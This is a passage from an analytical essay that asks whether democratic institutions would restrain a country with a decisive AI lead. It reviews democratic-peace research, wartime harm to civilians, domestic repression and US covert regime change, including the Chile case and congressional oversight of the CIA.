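Realists expect little restraint from a constitution. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself. In the realist view, a state is held back mainly by other states strong enough to resist it. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that "the internal excellence of states is a brittle basis of peace". Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898. Waltz, following Christopher Layne, thought they held back because a war would have benefited Germany, not because both were democracies.

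Waltz accepts that democracies rarely fight each other, but argues that strong ones often have no need to. The United States undermined Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, without openly using force. Waltz also cites the Dominican Republic, where Dominican officers overthrew the elected president, Juan Bosch, in 1963, and American troops arrived in 1965 while Bosch's supporters were trying to restore him. Waltz wrongly says that the American troops toppled Bosch, but the case still fits his argument, since a democracy used its army against a movement to bring back an elected leader.

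He also fears that democracies will start wars to make other countries democratic. Amodei's coalition comes uncomfortably close to this, since it would use its superiority to promote democracy.

Robert Wright applies similar reasoning to AI in Nonzero's *Winning the AI Race Could Be Bad* (February 2026). Wright, who wants talks with China and eventually some international control of AI, relies more on international law than Waltz does, but he too judges states by how they act abroad rather than how they govern at home. He lists American uses of force that he considers illegal, from the invasion of Grenada in 1983 to the attack on Venezuela in January 2026, and says China has not attacked a sovereign state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. That is too generous to China, whose forces kept fighting Vietnam along the border in the 1980s and killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988,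 though the American list is still much longer.

For most of the years in this comparison, the United States could send forces almost anywhere and China could not. If power explains the American record, a China with overwhelming AI might behave no better. Realism implies that any country's overwhelming lead, including China's, would be dangerous because it would remove the only thing that restrains that country. Bauschard fears what China might do before an American lead is complete, and a realist would also worry about what the United States would do afterwards.

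Imai and Lo's calculation makes it hard to explain the peace between democracies by shared enemies alone, which is evidence against the strongest version of realism. The restraint realists emphasize, fear of foreign retaliation, also does little to protect people from their own government, because foreign rivals rarely retaliate against a government for spying on its own citizens.

### The questions in dispute

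History and recent events can help to settle several of the points on which these views differ from the hopeful one:

1. **Are democracies less violent towards other states, foreign civilians and their own people?** The hopeful case needs them to be. Waltz doubts that democracy explains the peace, as does Sebastian Rosato, a prominent critic of the theory.
2. **Does secrecy free democratic leaders from the checks?** The covert operations of the Cold War show how overseers coped with secrecy before AI made the decisions themselves harder to explain.
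3. **Do governments give back surveillance powers they took in emergencies?** Goldsmith's account suggests that courts and legislatures tighten their control as a crisis fades. Posner and Vermeule expect Congress to lose interest.
4. **Have democracies held back with decisive weapons?** The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which makes those years one of the few tests of how a democracy behaves when no rival can answer in kind.
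5. **Do weapons that spare a country's own soldiers weaken restraint?** If voters object to wars mainly when their own soldiers die, machines that fight in their place would weaken public opinion as a check.
6. **Does AI remove the people whose refusal restrains a government?** The superintelligence argument assumes that it will, and the reply to it counts on insiders who can still leak or refuse.
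7. **How have the checks worked on military AI in 2025 and 2026?** The record is short, but it comes from the technology in question, during a race that both parties in Congress treat as urgent.

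## Are democracies less violent towards other states, foreign civilians and their own people?

Political scientists have tested two claims about democracy and war. The first, known as the democratic peace, is that democracies rarely go to war with each other. The second is that democracies are more peaceful towards all states, including dictatorships. The evidence for the first is much stronger, but anyone who expects a democracy with a large lead in AI to leave China alone is relying on the second.

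Ray, in *A Lakatosian View of the Democratic Peace Research Program*, sketched the democratic peace as a formula, modelled on Newton's law of gravity:

P = (1 − d₁ × d₂) / (Rᵉ + 1)

P is the probability of war between two states, d₁ and d₂ are their levels of democracy (from 0 to 1), R is the distance between them and e is a constant. For two full democracies, the probability is zero. A full democracy and a complete dictatorship have the same probability of war as two dictatorships, because d₁ × d₂ is zero for both pairs. Ray offered the formula as an analogy rather than a measured law, but it illustrates that a country's democracy does not necessarily protect an undemocratic opponent.

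### Counting pairs of states

Most studies treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation, so India and Nepal count once for 1970 and again for 1971. For each observation, researchers record how democratic each country was, whether the two were neighbours or allies, how their power compared and whether they went to war. A statistical model then estimates whether war was less common between two democracies than between otherwise similar pairs. A war usually means at least 1,000 deaths in battle. Many studies count militarised disputes instead, a much wider category that includes threats and shows of force. Britain and Iceland had several such disputes over fishing rights, in which their ships rammed each other, but they never came close to war.

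Ray reports that Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett examined 264,819 pair-years (one pair of countries in one year) from 1946 to 1986. Both countries were democracies in 17,876 of them, about 7 per cent, and they did not go to war with each other in any of these. Stuart Bremer also found no genuine war between democracies in 21,644 democratic pair-years between 1816 and 1965. The absence of war was statistically significant in both studies.

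The significance of finding no wars in 17,876 pair-years depends on how many we would expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that war breaks out in one ordinary pair-year out of 5,000. We would then expect three or four wars, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 per cent. If the ordinary rate is one in 10,000, that chance rises to 17 per cent, and the absence of war could easily be luck. Both calculations assume that pair-years are independent. But France and Belgium were at peace in 1971 for much the same reasons as in 1970, and a world war creates dozens of warring pairs at once. There is therefore a good deal less evidence than the number of pair-years suggests.

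Whether democracies have never fought a war with each other also depends on how a researcher defines democracy. In 1999 India and Pakistan, which both had elected governments, fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir, and probably more than 1,000 people died. Pakistan's army planned the operation, and people still dispute how much it told the prime minister, whom it overthrew a few months later. Kargil is either an exception to the democratic peace or evidence that elections do little to prevent war when the army does not answer to elected leaders.

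The evidence is weaker for the claim that democracies are peaceful towards all states. Tomz and Weeks (2013) point out in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* that democracies have avoided war mainly with each other. If voters simply disliked the deaths and costs of war, democracies would avoid it with all opponents. V-Dem's scores suggest that war also becomes more likely as the gap between two countries' levels of democracy widens. The gap between the United States and China is among the widest between major powers, even after the recent fall in the American score.

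Accountability may even make some wars more likely. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* found that a country tends to become more likely to start a conflict when its leader would be punished more for backing down, for instance because its democratic institutions have grown stronger. Its opponents expect it to stand firm, so its leader can expect them to give way. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won more than nine-tenths of the wars they started, compared with about three-fifths for dictatorships. They thought that leaders who have to face voters pick wars they expect to win. Alexander Downes later disputed the size of this advantage, partly because their analysis left out wars that ended in a draw. But if Reiter and Stam are right about the motive, this caution protects only strong opponents.

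### Why democracies might leave each other alone

One explanation for the democratic peace is shared norms. People in democracies are used to settling disputes by bargaining and voting, and they expect other democracies to do the same. Leaders of two democracies can therefore offer each other a compromise without fearing that the other will see it as a chance to attack, but they do not trust a dictator in this way.

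Another explanation is that leaders fear losing office. Voters may punish a leader for defeat or heavy losses in war, so elected leaders avoid wars that look hard to win and put great effort into any they fight. Democracies are therefore unattractive targets for one another. They also mobilise slowly and in public, because the government has to win over legislators and voters before it fights. When both sides mobilise this way, diplomats have time to find a settlement and neither government needs to fear a surprise attack.

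In *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003), Sebastian Rosato argued that the proposed causes of peace between democracies do not work as claimed. Democracies are supposed to apply their norm of compromise abroad, but Britain, France and the United States fought many colonial wars, and the United States secretly helped to subvert elected governments during the Cold War. Fear of losing office should restrain autocrats as well, because in the records Rosato used, autocrats who lost wars or fought costly ones were about as likely as democratic leaders to lose power, and more likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed. Democracies also do not always mobilise slowly or publicly. The US Congress has declared war in only five conflicts, while presidents have sent forces abroad hundreds of times. Rosato thought the peace between democracies since 1945 owed more to American power, because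 most of the democracies at peace with one another were in western Europe and the Americas, where the United States was dominant.

Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005) replied that Rosato had treated probabilistic claims as if they allowed no exceptions, and had ignored selection bias in his cases. Selection bias matters most when judging whether fear of losing office restrains leaders. As with Schultz's audience costs, the leaders with most to fear avoid the risk, so what happened to the few who lost a war is weak evidence of how much fear restrained the others.

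Michael Doyle, who did much to revive the democratic peace theory in the 1980s, replied that representative government, respect for individual rights and trade keep the peace only in combination, so finding that each is insufficient alone proves little. David Kinsella pointed out that colonial wars were not wars between democracies. These replies save the theory, but only as a claim about how democracies treat each other. If a democracy's habit of compromise applies only to states it recognises as fellow democracies, it would not have protected the people that democracy colonised.

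### Trade, shared enemies and other hidden causes

Erik Gartzke, who co-wrote the reply to Rosato, also doubts that democracy causes the peace. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) he argued that rich countries gain little from conquering land, since much of their wealth lies in skills and businesses that an army cannot easily carry off. Open capital markets also give governments a way to show they are serious without fighting. A threat that makes investors withdraw their money is expensive, so a rival has reason to believe it. When Gartzke added economic development, open capital markets and shared interests to his statistical model, the effect of democracy disappeared. Allan Dafoe (2011) changed some of Gartzke's statistical choices and found that the effect returned.

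If Gartzke is right, keeping chips from China cuts some of the economic ties that make war unattractive. The effect on the risk of war may be small, however. In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) found that pairs of democracies with stronger trade ties had fewer militarised disputes, but that the link was weak or almost absent for other pairs. This fits Doyle's view that trade and democracy work together to prevent war, and suggests trade was never a strong guarantee of peace between the United States and China.

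Researchers using nearly the same data have disagreed about these questions for decades, and *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning* (Chiba and Gartzke, 2021) explains why. If democracy leads states to share interests, and shared interests prevent war, a researcher who adjusts for interests removes part of democracy's effect and may conclude that it has none. If shared interests instead produce both democracy and peace, a researcher who does not adjust for them wrongly attributes their effect to democracy. The statistics look the same in both cases, so researchers have to rely on theory to decide whether to adjust for interests.

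Chiba and Gartzke used an instrumental variable to try to isolate the effect of democracy on conflict. Such a variable affects how democratic a country is, but affects war only through democracy. They chose the fertility rate because they argue that falling birth rates help countries become democratic. They then tested whether the differences in democracy explained by fertility were associated with fewer disputes between neighbouring countries from 1960 to 2010. They found that democracies were more likely than other states to attack democracies, which is the opposite of what the democratic peace theory predicts.

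Chiba and Gartzke assume that fertility affects conflict only through democracy, which is the weak point of their analysis. Birth rates fall as countries grow richer and women gain education, and they determine how many young men a country has twenty years later. Any of these could affect conflict directly. Their tests support the assumption, but no test can prove it, and a result this surprising needs support from more than one instrument.

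*Triangulating War* (2018) criticizes the method of counting pairs of states, because a quarrel between two states often depends on a third, as Waltz argued about Fashoda. Once the analysis accounted for common enemies, statistical support disappeared for both a peace between democracies and a similar peace between autocracies. But the dilemma over what to adjust for applies here too. Democracies may share enemies because they take each other's side, in which case adjusting for those enemies removes some of democracy's own effect. Like Chiba and Gartzke, *Triangulating War* studies disputes, many of which never come close to war.

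Imai and Lo calculate that a hidden cause could fully explain the link between democracy and peace only if it were at least 47 times as common in pairs of democracies as in other pairs of countries. If half of all democratic pairs had the hidden cause, only about one in a hundred other pairs could have it. Alliances, wealth and trade are spread far more evenly than that. The reasoning comes from the 1950s argument over smoking, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as other people, a hidden cause that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Imai and Lo calculate that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

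Such a cause could still exist, and the calculation does not show which feature of democracy keeps the peace. The democratic peace is probably real, and it is better established than any explanation for it.

### What voters will support

Survey researchers can test part of the theory by experiment, randomly assigning a form of government to a hypothetical country. In 2010, Tomz and Weeks told 762 British adults and 1,273 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked whether the respondent's own armed forces should attack the country's nuclear sites.

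| Sample | Support for attacking a non-democracy | Support for attacking a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| United States | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

People who read about a democracy thought it less threatening, and an attack on it more immoral, than people who read about a non-democracy did. They did not expect the attack to cost more or to be more likely to fail. At least among ordinary voters, this supports the explanation based on shared norms over the explanation that democracies are hard to defeat.

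Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argued that Americans are less willing to attack democracies largely because they imagine them as mostly white. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed their critics' data and found little sign of this. In an earlier survey, only about 16 per cent of respondents thought the democracy was likely to have a white majority, compared with 6 per cent for the non-democracy. In the critics' own main experiment, people who were told the country's racial make-up were still less willing to attack a democracy, and whether it was described as white or non-white made no significant difference to their support for a strike. In a larger follow-up survey, democracy had a smaller effect when the country was non-white, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Race could therefore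 still explain some of the effect, but it does not appear to explain most of it.

The result holds in most other places where researchers have tested it. In early 2023 a team repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies. The average effect was about half the size of the original. The effect was clear in Brazil, Germany, Israel, Japan and the United States, weaker in Nigeria and absent in India. Indian respondents showed the least support for democratic norms of the seven groups, and India has fought a neighbour that, for much of its history, held elections.

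Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, found the same reluctance to use force against democracies in a large survey in China. Chiba and Gartzke see this as a problem for the theory, because if people everywhere are reluctant to attack democracies, democracies should have less conflict with every kind of state, and they do not. A supporter can answer that public opinion constrains the Chinese government less than it constrains democratic ones. That is probably true, but then opinion matters only where institutions make governments respond to it, and the surveys do not measure institutions.

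The most important finding for AI is that 53 per cent of Americans in the survey supported a preventive attack on an autocracy about to acquire a powerful new weapon. A democracy watching a rival catch up in AI would be in a close to identical position. Voters may feel differently about a real attack. A CNN poll taken after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 found that most Americans disapproved, but by then the bombing was over.

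### Foreign civilians in war

Once a war has begun, democracy seems to offer enemy civilians little protection. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes found that among countries that fought interstate wars between 1816 and 2003, democracies were no less likely than other states to target civilians. Democracies were more likely to do so in wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down.

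Downes argues that governments attack civilians when they are desperate to win or to reduce their own losses, or when they want to clear people from land they mean to keep. Elected leaders have particular reason to feel desperate, because voters may punish them for defeat and for heavy casualties. On this account, the pressure from voters that keeps democracies out of some wars can make them more violent towards civilians in others. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, for example, cut off much of the country's food and contributed to the deaths of several hundred thousand civilians. The bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War fits the same pattern.

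In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), a study of all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found that regime type made no difference to how many civilians states killed on purpose. Countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, did not deliberately kill fewer civilians than countries that had not, even when the signatory was a democracy or both sides had signed. The kind of war mattered much more. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars with expansive aims.

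The two studies disagree about whether democracy makes violence against foreign civilians worse, and there may be too little data to tell. A few democracies, mainly Britain, France and the United States, fought most of the relevant wars of attrition, and much of the killing happened in the two world wars. But neither study found that democracies spare foreign civilians, so neither supports the hope that democratic institutions would restrain governments from using powerful AI against them.

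James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) gives more evidence that treaties work. It covered a wider set of rules, including those on prisoners and chemical weapons, and found that democracies broke treaties less often if they had ratified them, whereas ratification did little to improve the behaviour of autocracies. Voters may be part of the reason, since telling people in the 2023 seven-country survey that torture is against international law generally reduced their support for it. But compliance was worse on the treatment of civilians than on chemical weapons. The best predictor of whether one side obeyed the rules was whether the other side did, and this reciprocity gives little protection to an enemy too weak to retaliate.

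The South African War of 1899–1902 shows that a democracy's checks can help protect foreign civilians, but can come late. Britain was fighting two Boer republics, whose governments only white men could elect. To deprive Boer guerrillas of food and shelter, the British army burned farms and moved women and children into camps, where disease spread quickly. The British campaigner Emily Hobhouse visited the camps and published a report in June 1901. The leader of the opposition condemned "methods of barbarism", and the government sent a commission of women led by Millicent Fawcett to inspect the camps. Conditions improved, and by early 1902 the death rate had fallen sharply. By the end of the war about 28,000 Boers had died in the camps, most of them children.

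At least 14,000 Black Africans, and probably many more, died in separate camps that neither Hobhouse nor the commission investigated properly. The press, the opposition and an inquiry held the government to account, but only for its treatment of the victims whom the British public knew and cared about. No one in either set of camps could vote in a British election.

### Repression at home

There is considerably better evidence that democracies are less violent towards their own people. Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 civil wars, revolutions and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997 to see which led to genocide or the mass killing of political opponents. The odds were about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies. This is one of the strongest results in favour of democratic restraint.

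*Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004) found that democracy reduced torture, political imprisonment and killings by the state only in countries near the top of the democracy scale. Below that level, more democracy made no discernible difference. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong analysed 147 countries from 1976 to 1996, and let the data determine the shape of the relationship instead of assuming that every step towards democracy helps equally. A dictatorship that introduces flawed elections may therefore see no improvement, and a full democracy that loses some of its checks could lose most of the benefit.

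That last inference goes beyond the data, which mostly compare different countries rather than tracking one country as its score falls. A country with long experience of independent courts might behave better than others with the same score. Davenport and Armstrong also used a different index from V-Dem's, so we can't tell from the fall in the American V-Dem score whether the US has crossed their threshold.

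Democracy and low repression are linked partly by definition. Indices of democracy usually give a country a lower score for jailing opposition politicians, so countries with high scores tend to jail fewer of them. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones (2014) tested how well different measures predicted repression in cases not used to fit their statistical model. Democracy predicted some kinds of repression much better than others, which they attributed to the overlap in definitions. Features of a country's legal system were strong predictors, which is a reason to pay as much attention to courts as to elections.

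Threats weaken these protections. *What Stops the Torture?* (2010), by Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore, found that a state that tortured one year had a 93 per cent chance of doing so the next, and that states facing violent opposition rarely stopped, whatever their institutions. After the violence ended, countries with a free press and universal suffrage were considerably more likely to stop. But governments were less likely to stop when more institutions had the power to block a change of policy. Such checks protect whatever policy is already in place, so they help if they exist before an abuse starts but can make it harder to end one that is under way.

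Scrutiny can also change the form of abuse without reducing it much. Darius Rejali argued in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that police and soldiers in democracies turned to methods that leave no marks, such as electric shocks and sleep deprivation, because journalists and human rights groups were watching. Statistics based on reports of abuse may miss some of this torture. Mass surveillance by AI would be even harder to count, since it does not physically injure anyone. The low rates of killing and torture in full democracies are real evidence of restraint, but much weaker evidence about whether a government reads its citizens' messages.

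### When democracy erodes

Democracies can also become more aggressive abroad as they lose their checks at home. In *Democratic Backsliding and Foreign Policy*, Appel and Croco (2024) studied countries where elected leaders weakened the legislature, the courts and the press while keeping the outward form of democracy. Using records of events between countries from 2005 to 2018, they found that these states behaved more aggressively towards other countries than full democracies did. The result held when they used a method meant to account for backsliding not happening at random.

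One argument is that leaders in countries with weaker courts and legislatures gain from confrontation abroad. It shows supporters that the leader will take risks for them, and it draws attention to foreign policy, where the executive is strongest. It can also create a crisis that justifies emergency powers. If the confrontation goes wrong, the courts and legislature are less able to punish the leader.

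Appel and Croco count hostile statements as well as shows of military force, so their finding does not establish that backsliding leads to war. The American attacks on Iran in June 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026 came after V-Dem's score for the United States had begun to fall, but they are weak evidence that it does, because the United States also invaded Grenada, Panama and Iraq when its score was much higher. Backsliding may still have made the recent attacks easier.

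Autocracies also differ in how often they start conflicts. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Jessica Weeks, 2012) found that autocracies run by civilian elites who could remove their leader started no more conflicts than democracies did, while military regimes and personal dictatorships started more. After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, China looked fairly close to the restrained type, with a collective leadership and, from 1982, term limits for the president. It abolished those limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping now faces much weaker internal opposition than earlier leaders. Weeks's evidence suggests that this has made China more dangerous, for much the same reason that weaker checks would make a democracy more dangerous.

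### A strong democracy facing an autocratic rival

The democratic peace holds between democracies, so it would not protect China from a democracy with a large AI lead. Voters in that democracy would see China as more threatening, and an attack on it as less wrong, than if China were a democracy. Their leaders would still fear losing a war, but less so with a decisive lead, and Reiter and Stam's results suggest that democratic leaders do start wars they are confident of winning. The need to mobilise slowly and in public would restrain them only if the attack required mobilisation.

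None of this shows that China would be the better country to have in the lead. A personal dictatorship with the same advantage would have fewer checks, and its own people would have far more to fear from it. Harff's results, and those of Davenport and Armstrong, are good reasons to prefer living in the democracy, but they offer little reassurance to people in a country it might attack.

A decisive lead in AI might make wars easier to start but less deadly for civilians on the losing side while the armies are fighting. The governments Downes studied turned on civilians because they were desperate, and a country that can win within days has no cause for desperation. The danger to civilians would return if the winner tried to govern the defeated country. American-led forces overthrew Iraq's government in three weeks in 2003, but most of the civilian deaths came during the years of occupation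 that followed, many of them at the hands of insurgents and militias.

Valentino, Huth and Croco's findings suggest that harm to civilians depends more on a war's aims than on whether the attacker is a democracy. Defending Taiwan would be a limited aim, while replacing China's government would be an expansive one. Disrupting autocracies from the inside, as Amodei wishes to do, would be at least a step towards replacing them.

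## Does secrecy free democratic leaders from the checks?

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert US attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, compared with six open ones. Voters could not punish a president for operations they did not know about, and for about half of that period few members of Congress wanted to know about them. But archival records show that officials sometimes scaled back an operation or decided against one because they feared what Congress would do if the operation became public.

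### Sixty-four attempts

O'Rourke counts an attempt at regime change as covert if the US government did not publicly admit its role. She includes both failed and successful attempts, whether by assassination, coup, election interference, stirring up a revolt or arming rebels, but excludes ordinary spying. The public may still have known about an operation she counts as covert. Newspapers, for example, wrote about American aid to Afghan rebels for years while the government declined to confirm it. O'Rourke found that most of the operations did not stay secret.

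Most of the attempts also failed. The side that Washington backed took power in 25 of the 64 cases, or 39 per cent. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, reports that governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to have a military dispute with the United States over the next ten years. Governments that Washington had installed were no less likely to have one than countries it had left alone. The targeted countries were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing, though some of that violence might have happened anyway, because Washington probably tended to intervene in countries that were already unstable.

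Several of the targets were elected governments. *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo, 2023) lists six that the United States overthrew: Iran (1953), Guatemala (1954), the Congo (1960), British Guiana (1961–71), Brazil (1964) and Chile (1970–73). The United States also tried and failed in Indonesia and Syria, and it used covert means to influence foreign elections 16 times. Some entries are debatable, since British Guiana was still a colony when its elected government lost power in 1964, and Brazil's generals might well have acted without American encouragement. But the pattern is clear. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019), citing O'Rourke's book, reports that 44 of the 64 operations supported authoritarian forces and that at least six aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime.

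Democracies and autocracies can be compared on one kind of secret operation, interference in foreign elections. Dov Levin counted attempts to sway national elections abroad between 1946 and 2000, and found 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union and then Russia. The gap does not prove that democracies meddle more. American files are much more open, and Moscow controlled most of eastern Europe through its army, so it had few free elections there to influence. When its control of Hungary and Czechoslovakia slipped, it invaded them openly. Still, the American count shows that democratic institutions do not reliably keep a country from interfering in elections elsewhere.

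### A peace that holds in the open

The democratic peace is a finding about open war. *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* lists several reasons the theory's defenders give for thinking that covert operations don't contradict it: the targets were not stable, long-established democracies; the fighting fell short of what researchers count as a war between states; and the operations were secret, so liberal norms and institutions had no chance to stop them.

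The first two points do more to defend the statistics than to show that people in a target country are safe. Chile had elected every president since 1932, a longer record than many members of today's democratic alliances have. The third point concedes most of what matters for AI, because if institutions can stop only what they can see, a government can avoid them by acting in secret.

Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, used declassified American documents to test explanations of the democratic peace against the case of Chile. If shared norms keep the peace, officials should have been reluctant to subvert an elected president. If checks and balances keep it, the need to win over other institutions should have held them back. The documents were highly inconsistent with both explanations. They fitted selectorate theory better, a version of the argument that elected leaders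 avoid fights they might lose. A dictator can pay off a few generals, but an elected leader has to satisfy millions of people with successful policies, and so has no particular objection to attacking a weak democracy. Even this theory did not fully fit the case, because American leaders went ahead with plans that were unlikely to succeed and likely to end in public failure.

Some scholars see secrecy itself as a sign of restraint. Crandall, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace*, argue that leaders would lose their legitimacy at home if they openly attacked another democracy, so those who want to attack one do it covertly. An operation also has to stay fairly small for the government to be able to deny it, and the United States did not land marines in Chile. Secrecy does limit the force an attacker uses, but the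 harm in the target country can still be large. The military government that took power in Chile in 1973 killed or disappeared more than 3,000 people.

Governments also have other reasons to hide what they do. Washington concealed its attempts to overthrow the communist governments of Albania and Cuba, even though the norm of peace between democracies did not protect them. Preble describes Austin Carson's argument that rival powers keep their interventions quiet to stop small wars from growing. Soviet pilots fought in the Korean War under orders to speak over the radio only in memorised Chinese. American officials also had reason to keep quiet, because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. On Carson's account, secrecy can free leaders from a check that pushes them towards war. Preble doubts that the public is so warlike. In 2007 the Bush administration publicised Iran's part in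 attacks on American troops in Iraq, and there was no great public demand for escalation.

In a survey experiment by Carnegie and colleagues, respondents accepted covert interventions against democracies more readily than is assumed in the theory that presidents hide such operations because voters would condemn them. Even the respondents who valued transparency most weighed it against the benefits they expected from secrecy. An opinion poll from December 1974, during the uproar over the CIA, also suggests that many voters tolerated covert action. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm 2025) reports that 42 per cent of Americans thought the agency should work inside other countries to strengthen forces that served American interests and weaken those that opposed them, while 26 per cent thought it should not and most of the rest were unsure. Exposure alone may therefore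 not lose a president much support among voters, and to act as a check it has to reach somebody who objects and has power.

In *Stasis or Decay?*, Poznansky (2013) tries to keep the norm and explain the exceptions by arguing that leaders leave another democracy alone only as long as they expect it to remain one. John F. Kennedy reasoned in a similar way about the Dominican Republic. He preferred a decent democracy, but he would not give up on Rafael Trujillo's dictatorship until he was sure of avoiding another Castro.

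This may well describe how officials thought, but it gives other democracies very little protection. The intervening government makes the forecast itself, usually in secret, and has a strong incentive to conclude that an inconvenient democracy is collapsing. Its own interference can then help make the forecast come true.

### Did Congress make a difference?

For almost twenty years after the CIA was created in 1947, Congress hardly tried to oversee it. A few members of the armed services and appropriations committees were responsible for the agency, and they rarely asked it much. In 1956 the Senate voted 59 to 27 against creating a joint committee on intelligence. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had warned the White House that such a committee would want to know the policy behind each operation, which would draw in the State Department and the president. Ten years later Everett Dirksen,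 the Republican leader in the Senate, still said of the agency's mistakes, "You can't discuss them."

Smith (2019), in *Secret but Constrained*, found signs of restraint even when presidents acted in secret. During the Cold War, presidents were less likely to begin covert operations when the opposing party controlled Congress, and there was no sign that they used covert operations as a substitute for open force. After Congress reformed its oversight in 1975 and gave the minority party better access to information, the constraint depended less on which party controlled Congress.

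Smith's main result may not hold. Nedal and Schramm found duplicate entries and other mistakes in the data, and when they corrected these and reran Smith's code, divided government was no longer statistically significant in the main models. They have a rival explanation to defend, but the historical record also supports their criticism. Democrats held both houses of Congress for six of Eisenhower's eight years as president, and his administration was among the most eager users of covert action.

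Their own explanation is how much attention Congress paid to overseeing the intelligence agencies. They collected about 1.8 million speeches from the floor of Congress between 1945 and 1991 and picked out those that mentioned the CIA or intelligence. Software sorted these speeches into ten topics according to which words tended to occur together, and one topic was oversight of the agencies. They measured attention by that topic's share of all speeches in a year. They then used a version of O'Rourke's data to test whether the United States began fewer covert attempts at regime change in years when attention was high.

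The table gives the result as a t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A value below about −1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Model | Observations | t-statistic for attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, president in office and time since the last attempt | 5,050 country-years | −2.69 |
| Adding elections, presidential approval and party control | 5,050 country-years | −2.29 |
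| Adding features of the target country | 5,032 country-years | −1.91 |
| Yearly totals for the United States | 43 years | −2.13 |
| Yearly totals, with attention averaged over two years | 43 years | −1.74 |

Every estimate is in the direction the theory predicts, but some are not statistically significant. Nedal and Schramm estimate that a new operation was less than a third as likely when attention was high (the 90th percentile) as when it was low (the 10th). That figure comes from the third model, in which the effect of attention narrowly misses significance, although they describe attention as significant in all their main models.

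The thousands of country-years also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Attention has one value per year, the same for Chile as for France, so there are only 43 observations of it. The years of greatest attention were also the years of defeat in Vietnam, the Watergate scandal and better relations with Moscow, any of which might have made presidents more cautious. If operations had caused the speeches, though, years with more operations would have had more attention, and they had less.

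The timing also suggests that the reforms were not the only reason covert operations declined. The number of operations was already falling in the late 1960s, several years before the reforms, and it rose again under Ronald Reagan while many of the new rules were still in force. A law requiring the president to tell Congress about an operation does little to prevent it if nobody in Congress objects.

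### Chile: the checks arrive afterwards

Minutes and memoranda from inside the government are better evidence than speech counts because they record officials' reasons at the time. In September 1970 Chileans gave the socialist Salvador Allende the most votes for president. He promised to reach socialism through the ballot box (Schlotterbeck 2024, *September 11, 1973*). Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to keep him from taking office, and did not tell the State Department or the 40 Committee, the group of senior officials supposed to approve covert operations. Chilean officers who had been in touch with the agency tried to kidnap the head of the army, General René Schneider, because he opposed a coup, but they killed him. Allende became president anyway, and over the next three years the CIA spent about $8 million in Chile, much of it on opposition parties and newspapers.

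Almost nobody in Congress knew about the CIA's covert projects in Chile. The Church Committee later found that the 40 Committee had approved 33 of them since 1963, and that the CIA had briefed Congress on eight.

Some restraint did appear before the end. In 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson published documents showing that the telephone company ITT had worked with the CIA against Allende, and a Senate subcommittee under Frank Church began to investigate. Nedal and Schramm quote later discussions within the government. In June 1973 the diplomat Harry Shlaudeman said that the danger of exposure now lay mainly in Washington, and John Kubisch, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, thought the benefits of continuing to fund the opposition did not justify the risk. After a failed coup later that month, Kubisch came to support the funding. In August the 40 Committee approved more money,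 but it did not take on new partners or make firmer promises to the officers planning a coup, so that it could deny involvement.

The coup in Chile came on 11 September 1973. The Church Committee's staff found no hard evidence that the United States had directly assisted it, so the investigation before the coup may have limited Washington's involvement with the plotters. But it did not save Allende, who died that day, or Chilean democracy, which did not return until 1990. The former CIA director Richard Helms, who had misled senators about Chile, pleaded no contest to a minor charge in 1977 and received a $2,000 fine and a suspended sentence. Future directors could reasonably conclude that they would face little punishment for lying to Congress.

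The most important consequence was the Hughes–Ryan Amendment, which Congress passed in December 1974 after *The New York Times* had revealed the spending in Chile. It required the president to approve each CIA covert operation personally and report it to six committees. The same month, the newspaper reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and within weeks the Senate set up the Church Committee. Foreigners gained some protection largely because the CIA had also wronged Americans. Nedal and Schramm find that revelations of abuses at home did more than coups abroad to provoke the big fights over oversight.

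In 1976 Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order, partly to head off stricter legislation. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee the same year, and the House followed in 1977.

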